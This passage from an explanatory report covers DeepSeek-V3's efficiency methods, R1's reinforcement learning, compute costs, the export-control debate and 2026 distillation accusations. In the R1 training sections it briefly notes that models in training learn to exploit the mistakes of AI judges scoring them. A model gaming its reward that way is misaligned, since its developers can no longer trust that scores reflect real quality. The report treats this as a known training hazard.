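Multi-head latent attention compresses the keys and values into one short list of numbers and stores little else. V3 keeps 576 numbers per layer for each token, at two bytes each:

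576 × 2 bytes × 61 layers ≈ 70 kilobytes per token

Llama 3.1 405B needs 516 kilobytes. For a document of 100,000 tokens, that is about 7 gigabytes for V3 and 52 for Llama.

The method mainly saves memory during inference. Export rules don't explain its use well, because the H800 has as much memory as the H100. Saving memory helps a company with few chips for serving users, but it also helps any company that sells access to a model. Meta had already adopted a simpler method for the same purpose, in which several parts of the attention mechanism share one set of keys and values.

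DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, described how the idea originated in a July 2024 interview, available in English as ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. A young researcher reviewed how attention mechanisms had evolved and thought of designing an alternative, and a team then spent months getting it to work. DeepSeek first used it in V2, the model before V3. V2's low price in May 2024 set off a price war among Chinese developers.

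### 8-bit arithmetic

Developers had mostly trained large models with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek did most of V3's matrix multiplications in an 8-bit format called FP8. Each number takes half the space, and a chip can in theory do twice as many operations per second. DeepSeek also used FP8 to send tokens to their experts, which halved that part of the traffic.

Eight bits can represent only a narrow range of values. The usual approach is to scale a whole table of numbers so that the largest fits, but then one extreme value pushes the rest towards zero. DeepSeek instead scaled numbers in much smaller groups, each made up of 128 intermediate values or a 128 × 128 block of weights. It also found that the H800 rounds too coarsely when adding up 8-bit products, with errors of nearly 2 percent in one test, so it moved the running total to a more precise part of the chip at regular intervals. In trials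 on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the training error stayed within 0.25 percent of that of the 16-bit version.

The H100 has the same 8-bit hardware, so its owners had just as much to gain from FP8. Nvidia's software had supported FP8 training for some time, though Zhao and colleagues say no openly released large model had used it before V3. A shortage of chips may have made DeepSeek more willing to take the risk. FP8 makes each operation faster but does not reduce the number of operations, so it lowers the cost of a training run but not its compute in FLOP.

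### DualPipe and custom communication code

V3 is far too large for a single chip. DeepSeek divided the model's layers into 16 stages, placed each stage on a different group of chips, and spread the experts in each layer over 64 chips. Batches of text pass through the stages in order. Chips lose time waiting for the previous stage and for tokens from other servers. The transfers between servers took about as long as the calculations, so doing one after the other would have left the chips idle about half the time.

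DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, pairs batches so that a chip can calculate on one while data for the other is in transit. It also feeds batches from both ends of the assembly line, which shortens the idle periods at the start and finish. To keep data moving, DeepSeek's engineers wrote their own communication code, partly in a low-level Nvidia instruction language, and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to run it.

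These methods address slow communication, so they fit the scarcity hypothesis better than anything else in V3. But most of the delay they hide comes from the network between servers, which the export rule did not restrict. DeepSeek also notes that DualPipe saves time even when there is little communication to hide.

The clearest effect of the H800 is that DeepSeek trained V3 without tensor parallelism, a method in which the chips in a server split up each matrix multiplication and exchange partial results in every layer. Meta used this method to train Llama 3.1 405B on H100s, but the H800's NVLink was too slow for it. DeepSeek therefore had to save memory in other ways, such as recalculating some intermediate results instead of storing them.

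Most of V3's main ideas have roots in work from before the October 2022 controls:

| Part of V3 | What it mainly saves | Do the H800's slow links explain it? | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Arithmetic | No, it increases traffic | Google papers of 2017 and 2021 |
| Four-server limit | Traffic between servers | Partly | A similar limit in DeepSeek-V2 (2024) |
| Latent attention | Memory during inference | No | DeepSeek-V2; shared keys and values since 2019 |
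| 8-bit arithmetic | Time per operation, memory | Slightly | Studies of 8-bit training by 2022 |
| DualPipe and communication code | Time lost to waiting | Partly | Pipeline schedules from 2018, 2021 and 2023 |
| No tensor parallelism | NVLink traffic | Yes | Not a new method |

### Compute and cost

Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to change the weights. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

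C ≈ 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The figure of 250 billion operations per token gives a slightly higher total, 3.7 × 10^24, because it includes the operations for comparing tokens with one another. Some people doubted that such a good model could have needed so little compute. Epoch AI found the total plausible, since it implies that DeepSeek used about 23 percent of its chips' theoretical 8-bit speed.

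DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours for the main training run, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer documents and 5,000 for post-training. The total is 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

This is the cost of running the final training process once. It excludes salaries and, as DeepSeek said plainly, earlier research and experiments. CSIS mistakenly lists post-training among the omissions, but DeepSeek's table includes it. However, post-training used outputs from one of DeepSeek's own R1 reasoning models, and the 5,000 chip-hours listed for post-training are surely too few to cover training that model as well. OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had also trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. If so, that would add another hidden cost.

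DeepSeek's total spending was far higher. CSIS cites an estimate by the consultancy SemiAnalysis, based on anonymous industry sources, that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation and had spent $1.63 billion on servers, roughly 290 times the quoted training cost.

V3 took fewer chip-hours than Llama 3.1 405B because it needed less computation. Meta's model took 30.84 million chip-hours, as the software developer Simon Willison pointed out, and about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP per chip-hour. V3 used 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP over 2.664 million chip-hours, which is the same rate. DeepSeek therefore got about as much work per hour from an H800 as Meta did from an H100. Its 8-bit arithmetic and communication code allowed it to match Meta, which used 16-bit numbers and had faster links.

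Almost all of the saving came from doing fewer operations. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, about one-eleventh of Llama's 405 billion, and the two models trained on about the same amount of text. The engineering was still necessary, because a mixture-of-experts model would have run much more slowly if its chips had waited for every transfer. But DeepSeek's own ratio of communication to calculation implies that overlapping the two made training at most about twice as fast. The engineering that best fits the chip restriction therefore saved much less than the mixture-of-experts design, an idea Google had published years earlier.

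### V3 against the trend

Llama 3.1 405B came out in July 2024, five months before V3, and used roughly 12 times as much compute, but V3 did better overall in DeepSeek's tests. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, it should fall by a factor of r^(m/12) in m months. Over five months, that is a factor of 1.6 at a rate of 3× a year, or 2.1 at 6×. A factor of 12 in five months would require a rate of several hundred times a year.

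But Llama 3.1 405B is an easy model to beat, because it was dense and reputedly inefficient. Other comparisons give very different answers:

| Earlier model | Months before V3 | Its compute relative to V3's | Predicted at 3× a year | Predicted at 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 5 | 12× | 1.6× | 2.1× |
| Llama 3 70B | 8 | 2× | 2.1× | 3.3× |
| GPT-4 (outside estimate) | 21 | 6× | 6.8× | 23× |

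The last two rows, where V3 looks ordinary, understate its efficiency because V3 is a better model than either Llama 3 70B or the original GPT-4. Epoch AI says Llama 3 70B scores significantly lower than V3 and attributes the difference to algorithmic progress, since it lacks many of V3's design improvements. A fair test would compare V3 with an earlier, efficiently trained model that was about as good.

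The closest thing to such a test comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, compared V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained 9 to 12 months before he wrote, in January 2025. The argument goes as follows:

1. The cost of a given capability falls about 4× a year, so a model as good as Sonnet should by then have cost three to four times less.
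2. V3 was somewhat worse than the best American models, by an amount equivalent to about a factor of two in training cost.
3. A model on the trend would therefore have cost about eight times less than Sonnet.
4. Sonnet cost "a few $10M's", so V3 was "on-trend at best".

If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was about five times cheaper, a little short of the predicted eight. This result depends heavily on the factor of two in the second step. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed roughly as well as Sonnet, and without that factor the trend predicts a model only three to four times cheaper, which V3 beat. Amodei runs a competitor, had already argued for stronger export controls and gave no exact cost for Sonnet. His comparison is also in dollars, so it includes cheaper hardware as well as better algorithms.

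Even so, Sonnet is a better benchmark than Llama. V3 was probably well ahead of other models with published training details, but close to what the best American laboratories could do in private. If so, it doesn't clearly exceed the trend, and developers could make gains of this size without a compute shortage.

### The 2025 dispute over export controls

The argument about V3 became public in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT in Apple's US App Store, and Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value in one day.

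Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls backfired and may have accelerated China's progress. In its account, American companies with vast amounts of compute feel little pressure to use it well, while Chinese engineers look for better methods because they cannot solve problems by adding more chips. The law professor Angela Zhang (2025) likewise argues that the restrictions spurred the innovations they were meant to prevent. The Diplomat (2025) argues that the controls created real obstacles but also steered Chinese companies away from copying the massive investment of American companies.

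These arguments combine the claim that the controls led DeepSeek to find efficient methods with the claim that China ended up with better AI than it would have had without the controls. The controls backfired only if the second claim is true. It could be false even if the first is true, if the new methods only partly made up for the missing chips.

Defenders of the controls mostly attacked the second claim. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) accepts that the controls forced DeepSeek to search for tricks, but points out that nobody would advise Meta or OpenAI to give up 90 percent of their compute to become more inventive. It also argues that V3's gains were within the range informed observers expected. CSIS asks how much further ahead China might be without the controls, and notes that American companies can apply DeepSeek's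 published methods to far more chips.

Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim made three replies in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025):

- Efficiency gains are a normal part of AI development, and American companies also work to get more from fixed compute budgets.
- Scarcity limits experiments as well as encouraging thrift. If having less compute led to better innovation, small start-ups would lead the field.
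- The controls had not had time to work. High-Flyer bought 10,000 A100s before they began, and DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that the first rule had failed to cover.

The comparison with start-ups is weaker than it looks, because most start-ups lack money and experienced staff as well as chips. A chip shortage is most likely to lead to new methods at a company like DeepSeek, which had a rich parent company and a strong team. The point about timing is stronger, but it also works against the critics. If the H800 was almost as good as the H100, the link restriction was too mild to explain a large jump in efficiency. CSIS cites reporting that there was almost no demand for large-scale chip smuggling while the H800 and A800 were legal, because Chinese buyers found them good enough.

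Both sides quoted Liang, who said in the 2024 interview that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the bans on advanced chips. This supports the critics' premise that DeepSeek faced a real shortage. It also suggests that Liang would have preferred more chips, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the controls helped. In the same interview, he said DeepSeek studied new model designs to get more capability from limited resources. But he also said that anyone on the team could use the training cluster without approval, so compute was not so scarce that managers had to ration experiments.

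Liang also estimated that the best Chinese laboratories needed four times as much compute as the best foreign ones for the same result. He attributed a factor of two to model design and training methods and another to data. CSIS treats a similar remark as a measure of the penalty for using H800s, but in ChinaTalk's translation Liang doesn't mention the chips in this context. If his estimate was right, Chinese laboratories were still less efficient than their rivals after almost two years of controls. That is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the scarcity hypothesis, although the gap could have been larger before.

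High-Flyer's history is another possible explanation for DeepSeek's skill. The fund's business includes high-frequency trading, in which firms invest heavily in faster computing and networks so they can act on news a fraction of a second before their rivals. According to CSIS, High-Flyer was working intensely on this kind of efficiency before the controls existed. Amodei also denied that the controls were the main cause of DeepSeek's innovations and credited its talented engineers. He thought DeepSeek's reported 50,000 chips were within a factor of two or three of what the major American AI companies had.

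The controls may have given DeepSeek a reason to save compute, but other Chinese companies faced the same controls and made different choices. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, released three months before V3, was a dense model that needed 394 billion operations per token, over 50% more than V3, and scored lower in DeepSeek's tests.

DeepSeek trained V3 during a fairly mild phase of the controls, when its engineers could make up for the H800's slow links by rearranging the work. The H20, which replaced the H800 in China, has arithmetic performance 6.7 times worse than the H100's, according to RAND, and rearranging the work can't make up for that.

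## DeepSeek-R1: reinforcement learning and more computing at the time of use

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, a month after V3. R1 has the same design and number of parameters as V3 but is far better at mathematics and programming. DeepSeek achieved this improvement with extra training that cost about a twentieth as much as V3's. Much of the compute behind R1's results is used each time someone runs the model, so a count of training compute doesn't include it.

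### Reinforcement learning on checkable problems

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers usually begin by fine-tuning the model on good examples. For R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, DeepSeek skipped that step and applied reinforcement learning to V3 straight after pre-training. It used problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic whose answers a computer could check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the process, and the journal *Nature* published a revised version of the paper that September.

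A program compared R1-Zero's final answers to mathematics problems with the known answers, and ran the model's code for programming problems on a set of tests. The model earned one reward for a correct answer and another for presenting its reasoning and answer in the required format. These rewards did not depend on the quality of the reasoning. DeepSeek chose not to use another AI model as a judge, because a model in training tends to learn to exploit the judge's mistakes and retraining the judge would have taken more compute.

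The scoring rule is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer's score depends on how it compares with the rest of the group. If answer i earns reward r_i, its "advantage" is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model writes four answers in the right format and only one is correct. The format reward is the same for all four and cancels out, which leaves rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

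- The correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73.
- Each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

Training then makes the correct answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If two of the four answers were correct, the advantages would be +1 for each correct answer and −1 for each wrong one, so a success counts for more when it is rare. If all four were correct, or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. Training therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

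The full rule adjusts the model to increase

J = average over the group of min(ρ_i × A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_i) − β × D

Here ρ_i is the probability of answer i under the adjusted model, divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The clip limits how much the model can gain by changing that probability in a single update. D measures how far the model has moved from an earlier copy of itself, and β sets the penalty for moving. At each of R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps, DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of more than five million answers.

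The older standard method, PPO, trains a second model to predict the reward. That model is usually about as large as the first, so it takes a lot of memory and compute. GRPO uses the group average instead. DeepSeek recommends it especially for training large models "with constrained resources", which fits the scarcity hypothesis. But DeepSeek also had a technical reason to drop the second model, since the reward is hard to predict from a half-finished answer that the first model may later revise. In a trial on a 16-billion-parameter model, carefully tuned PPO came close to GRPO's accuracy, so GRPO's main benefit was that it used less memory and compute.

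### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6 percent before reinforcement learning to 77.9 percent after. Its answers also grew much longer. The model increasingly went back over its steps and tried other approaches, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common.

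DeepSeek did not show R1-Zero examples of this behaviour during reinforcement learning, but the model started from V3, whose pre-training data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, including worked solutions. According to DeepSeek, V3 could already produce plausible solutions some of the time, and reinforcement learning picked out and strengthened the ones that worked.

R1-Zero was awkward to use. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the pre-trained V3 and used a longer process:

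1. It fine-tuned the model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. Most began as correct R1-Zero answers, which human annotators and V3 then rewrote.
2. It ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems again, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
3. It sampled many answers from the resulting model and kept the correct ones, which gave about 600,000 reasoning examples. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned the pre-trained V3 on the whole set.
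4. It ran a final 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. The last 400 included general requests, which other models scored for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek kept this part short because R1 would otherwise have learned to exploit those models' mistakes.

R1 scored 79.8 percent on the AIME, only slightly higher than R1-Zero. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general writing and question answering, R1 scored 87.6 percent and R1-Zero scored 24.7 percent. The later training stages thus mostly made the model more useful for ordinary requests.

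*DeepSeek-R1* gives these costs, which assume a rental price of $2 per chip-hour:

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The $294,000 does not include the $5.576 million DeepSeek reported for V3. It also leaves out trial runs on a smaller model, which used A100 chips, and failed approaches such as rewarding each reasoning step separately.

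While training V3, each H800 did about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP an hour. At that rate, 147,000 chip-hours come to roughly 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 5 percent of V3's total. The true figure is probably lower, because chips do less arithmetic per hour when a model is generating text than when it is training on it.

### How longer reasoning raises accuracy

A model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every token it writes, about two operations per active parameter. If it answers at once, it can do only a few tokens' worth of arithmetic on the problem. Writing out its reasoning lets it do more, and it can use each result in the next step, check its work and abandon an approach that fails. On problems from 2024 mathematics contests, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem and solved 61.8 percent. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, wrote an average of 711 tokens and solved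 24.7 percent. R1 used fewer than 7,000 tokens on the easier problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest.

Another way to use more inference compute is to sample many answers and take the most common one. This works when correct answers agree and wrong ones scatter. If a model reaches the right answer 40 percent of the time and no single wrong answer more than 10 percent of the time, the right answer will almost always win a vote among 64 samples. If one wrong answer is more common than the right one, voting makes the result worse. On the AIME, voting over 64 samples raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3 to 13.4 percent.

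With a better model, voting can make up for a large difference in size. DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate R1. It scored 55.5 percent on the AIME with one answer per question and 83.3 percent with 64 votes, while R1 scored 79.8 percent with one answer. The inference compute, for each token of answer length, was:

Small model: 2 × (7 × 10^9) × 64 ≈ 9.0 × 10^11 FLOP

R1: 2 × (37 × 10^9) × 1 = 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP

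If the answers were equally long, the small model used about 12 times as much inference compute to match a model with nearly 100 times as many total parameters. The AIME has only 30 questions a year, so the two scores differ by about one question. R1's score also rose to 86.7 percent with 64 votes.

### Trading training compute for inference compute

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* how a developer who expects to sample many answers can plan for this before training. A smaller model takes less compute to train and to sample from, so with the same compute budgets the developer can train it on more text and draw more answers from it.

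The experiment used 2.56 × 10^19 FLOP of training compute and an inference budget of 2 × 10^9 FLOP per token. Within these budgets, a model with 37 million parameters can train on about 115 billion tokens and make 27 attempts at each question, while a model with 901 million parameters can train on about 5 billion tokens and make one attempt. On simple reasoning questions, the small model succeeded 57.9 percent of the time and the large one 18.4 percent. Small models trained for longer did better on all eight tasks in the study.

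All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger ones. Roberts and colleagues counted a question as solved if any attempt was right. If each attempt has probability p of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.1 and k = 27, that is 94 percent, but the user benefits only if they can find the correct attempt among the wrong ones. This is easy for code that comes with good tests and hard for medical advice. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) supports this with a mathematical model in which extra attempts are a better use of compute than extra training if the checker is good and the task is easy enough.

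Using more computation to answer a question works badly for recalling facts, because it cannot supply a fact that the model never learned. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, gave 14 reasoning models factual questions to answer from memory. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, with almost no gain in accuracy. When GPT-5 mini's reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens, its share of false answers on one test rose by more than 15 percentage points. In several models, most of the new errors were on questions the model had declined to answer after shorter reasoning. Gemini 2.5 improved when its reasoning limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, because the lower limit had cut its reasoning short, but on one test a further increase to 2,048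 made no difference.

R1's scores show the same contrast. It beat GPT-4o on the AIME, 79.8 percent to 9.3, but lost on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, 30.1 percent to 38.2. Long reasoning can also waste compute on problems a model cannot solve. According to *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025), 97 percent of the open models tested used significantly more compute on wrong reasoning than on correct reasoning.

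### Passing R1's ability to smaller models

DeepSeek used the same collection of about 800,000 examples to fine-tune six open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. This is distillation, with R1's line of models as the teacher. To see whether small models could learn as much by themselves, DeepSeek also took the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model and trained it directly with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. *DeepSeek-R1* reports these scores, in percent:

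| Test | Distilled from R1 | Direct reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 72.6 | 47.0 |
| MATH-500 (contest mathematics) | 94.3 | 91.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 62.1 | 55.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.2 | 40.2 |

Distillation won on every test and needed very little compute. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total, and DeepSeek went through them two or three times. For the 32-billion-parameter model, this comes to

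6 × (32 × 10^9) × (4.3 × 10^9) × 2.5 ≈ 2 × 10^21 FLOP

That is less than a thousandth of the compute used to train V3. The figure excludes the training of R1, which generated the examples, and Alibaba's pre-training of the base model.

Direct reinforcement learning worked even less well on smaller models. In DeepSeek's early attempts, general-purpose models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters did not improve meaningfully on the AIME, and their answers became longer but repetitive. DeepSeek saw large gains only with models of 32 billion parameters or more, although a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics scored 22.3 percent after reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9 percent for an ordinary fine-tuned version.

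The method's benefit therefore appears to depend on scale, so a laboratory limited to small models could easily have missed it. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical, but that going beyond existing abilities may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

### Consequences for oversight based on training compute

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that early reasoning models gained about as much on three mathematics and science tests as they would have from ten times more pre-training. If this also holds for R1, which was built on V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, then R1 performs like a 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP model in those subjects. Such a model would exceed the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but R1's actual training compute was only about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, even counting the later training,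 which added about 5 percent.

Distillation further weakens the link between training compute and capability. The distilled 32-billion-parameter model gained most of its reasoning ability from about 2 × 10^21 FLOP of extra training, which many companies and universities could afford. DeepSeek also published the weights of R1 and the distilled models.

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Toby Ord (2025) gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference compute to perform like one trained with 10^27 FLOP. He also cites an estimate that ten times more inference compute is worth three to ten times more pre-training compute. By that estimate, 10,000 times more inference compute (four tenfold increases) is worth between 3^4 = 81 and 10^4 = 10,000 times more pre-training compute. At the low end, the model would only match one trained with about 10^26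 FLOP. Many methods also stop improving after a few tenfold increases in inference compute.

Ord expects the problem to appear first on a few important tasks, because a user can afford an enormous increase in inference when there are only a few questions to answer. This matters for weapons, where a malicious user may need only a few good answers. For ordinary commercial use, he argues that heavy inference makes open or stolen weights somewhat less valuable, since whoever holds them still has to pay to run the model.

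He does not conclude that governments should abandon thresholds. Models with the most training compute can use extra inference too, so the most capable systems will probably still be above the line. His suggestions include:

- testing models with large inference budgets before judging their risks;
- adding a lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to reason at length;
- relying more on direct tests of capability.

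The lower threshold would have covered R1 but would also make the rules more complicated.

Developers can also use inference compute internally, by having a model write high-quality answers and then training on them, as DeepSeek did on a modest scale for R1. Ord notes that this counts as training compute. He worries that a company could keep improving its internal models this way without outsiders knowing how capable they had become.

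### Chips as a limit on wide use

Chip controls may remain partly effective even where training thresholds stop working, because heavy inference needs hardware. If each task takes 100 times more inference compute, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks at once. Ord makes this calculation for a newly trained model, whose developer could otherwise run perhaps millions of copies on its training cluster. A country with few chips might have the weights of an excellent model but be unable to offer it to its whole population.

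The small distilled model from the AIME example shows how much depends on the number of users. Suppose each answer takes 8,793 tokens, R1's average on the contest problems. Sampling 64 answers then takes

2 × (7 × 10^9) × 8,793 × 64 ≈ 7.9 × 10^15 FLOP

An H800 running as efficiently as in V3's training could do this in 24 seconds. Ten million such questions a day would occupy about 2,700 of these chips. Text generation is less efficient than training, so the actual time and number of chips would be higher. One person could still use a single chip, but a national service would need thousands.

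Chip controls can therefore limit how widely people use a model but do little to stop a small group from using it on a few problems. They are also harder to enforce for inference than for training, because a large training run needs a big cluster in one place, but a company can spread inference over many smaller data centres and providers. Ord expects this to make export controls, monitoring of data centres and identity checks on cloud customers less effective at preventing the spread of AI. The total number of chips would still matter, but regulators would have more places to watch.

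### Whether scarcity explains R1

OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, four months before R1. OpenAI had far more compute than DeepSeek and faced no export controls. It showed that o1's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more inference compute, so discovering these effects did not require a shortage of chips. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, an early 2025 analysis of American AI policy, argues that o1 gave competitors an immediate reason to follow and that similar models were bound to appear quickly.

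DeepSeek still had to work out much of the method, because OpenAI did not publish its own. DeepSeek had introduced GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, in early 2024, before o1 came out. The 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that it improved with reinforcement learning also predates o1, so it could not have learned to reason from o1's outputs. DeepSeek may already have been close to the idea of using reinforcement learning to train models to reason. R1 roughly matched o1 on the AIME, scoring 79.8 percent to o1's 79.2, but it scored lower on graduate-level science and much lower on factual recall.

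When serving users, a company short of chips would most want to save computing, but R1 also does not do this. It wrote 12 times as many tokens as GPT-4o on the contest problems. GRPO fits the scarcity hypothesis better because it removes a large second model from training, but it is only one part of the method.

Laboratories with plenty of chips then used much more compute for reinforcement learning. xAI reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training on Grok 4 in 2025. Ord estimates the reinforcement learning compute at about 10^26 FLOP, more than 500 times the rough estimate for R1. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. So companies that could buy as many chips as they could afford also moved away from ever-larger pre-training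 runs.

It is unclear whether chips limited R1's training. DeepSeek used 512 H800s, a quarter of the number it had used for V3, for under 12 days in total. It may have needed its other chips for different work, and Rhodium Group notes that DeepSeek called restricted access to chips a significant impediment. But in software engineering, DeepSeek said that evaluating each answer took so long that it could not apply much reinforcement learning. R1 consequently did only moderately better than V3 on a test of repairing real software, solving 49.2 percent of the problems compared with V3's 42.0 percent.

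## Training on rivals' outputs: the distillation dispute of 2026

DeepSeek distilled its own R1 model into small Qwen and Llama models. In 2026, American AI companies and the US government accused Chinese laboratories of distilling American models without permission on a very large scale. If they are right, part of the efficiency that many observers credited to chip shortages came from compute that American companies had paid for.

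### How a teacher's answers save compute

Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong, so reinforcement learning on hard problems starts slowly. Suppose a model solves a certain type of problem 1 percent of the time. The chance that at least one of 16 answers is right is

1 − 0.99^16 ≈ 15 percent

so about 85 percent of the groups teach it nothing. Now suppose the developer first fine-tunes the model on a stronger model's worked solutions, and its success rate rises to 30 percent. The chance becomes 1 − 0.7^16, or 99.7 percent, and nearly every group is useful. The student's developer has skipped the slowest part of the search. The teacher's developer had to pay for that part, as well as for pre-training and for experiments that failed.

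The answers themselves are cheap. Suppose a teacher that uses 200 billion parameters per token writes 100 billion tokens, and a student the size of DeepSeek-V3 trains on them once:

Writing the answers: 2 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^11 = 4 × 10^22 FLOP

Training on them: 6 × (37 × 10^9) × 10^11 ≈ 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP

Each figure is about 1 percent of V3's training compute. Training the teacher until it could write such answers took most of the compute, but the student's compute total doesn't include that training.

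In its strict sense, distillation trains a student model to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token, as in the original 2015 method. Nathan Lambert, who works on the open model Olmo, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that companies selling access to their models don't reveal those probabilities. A rival can only train on the text. Distillation is also legitimate in many settings. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an industry brief, counts distillation as authorised when a company uses its own models or an open model whose licence permits it.

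### How much compute it saves

DistilBERT needed only about 3 percent of its teacher's training compute, but it was a small model from 2019 with a narrow range of uses.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) looked for a more recent figure. Distilling R1 into Qwen models saved several-fold in pre-training compute on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, and several orders of magnitude on MATH, a set of contest problems. Such different results suggest that the saving depends heavily on the subject. Evidence on broader ability is thinner:

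- Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so six is an upper limit on what distillation contributed.
- OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time, though the mini models do worse on tests of factual recall.

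Neither example measures training compute directly, and Epoch AI calls this evidence shoddy. It tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the training compute needed several-fold, but probably less than tenfold, if the student model has to be good at a broad range of tasks. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.AI (also called Zhipu) combined. If that guess is right, distillation would narrow such a gap but not close it.

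A student model also needs enough capacity of its own. The smallest model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9 percent on the AIME, compared with 79.8 percent for R1.

### The accusations, February to September 2026

Suspicions about DeepSeek go back to 2024. According to Just Security, Microsoft security researchers saw people with alleged links to the company take large amounts of data from OpenAI's service that year.

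Anthropic published the first detailed figures in February 2026. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges with Claude models (each a request and the model's reply) to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which the company said had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. When it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. OpenAI made similar accusations against Chinese companies early in the year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

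The White House joined the dispute in April. In a memo quoted by PC Gamer, Michael Kratsios, who heads its science and technology office, accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He planned to share information with American AI companies and help them coordinate, ASIS International reports. In July the administration accused Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, by methods that were "covert" but not necessarily illegal, according to Fortune (2026).

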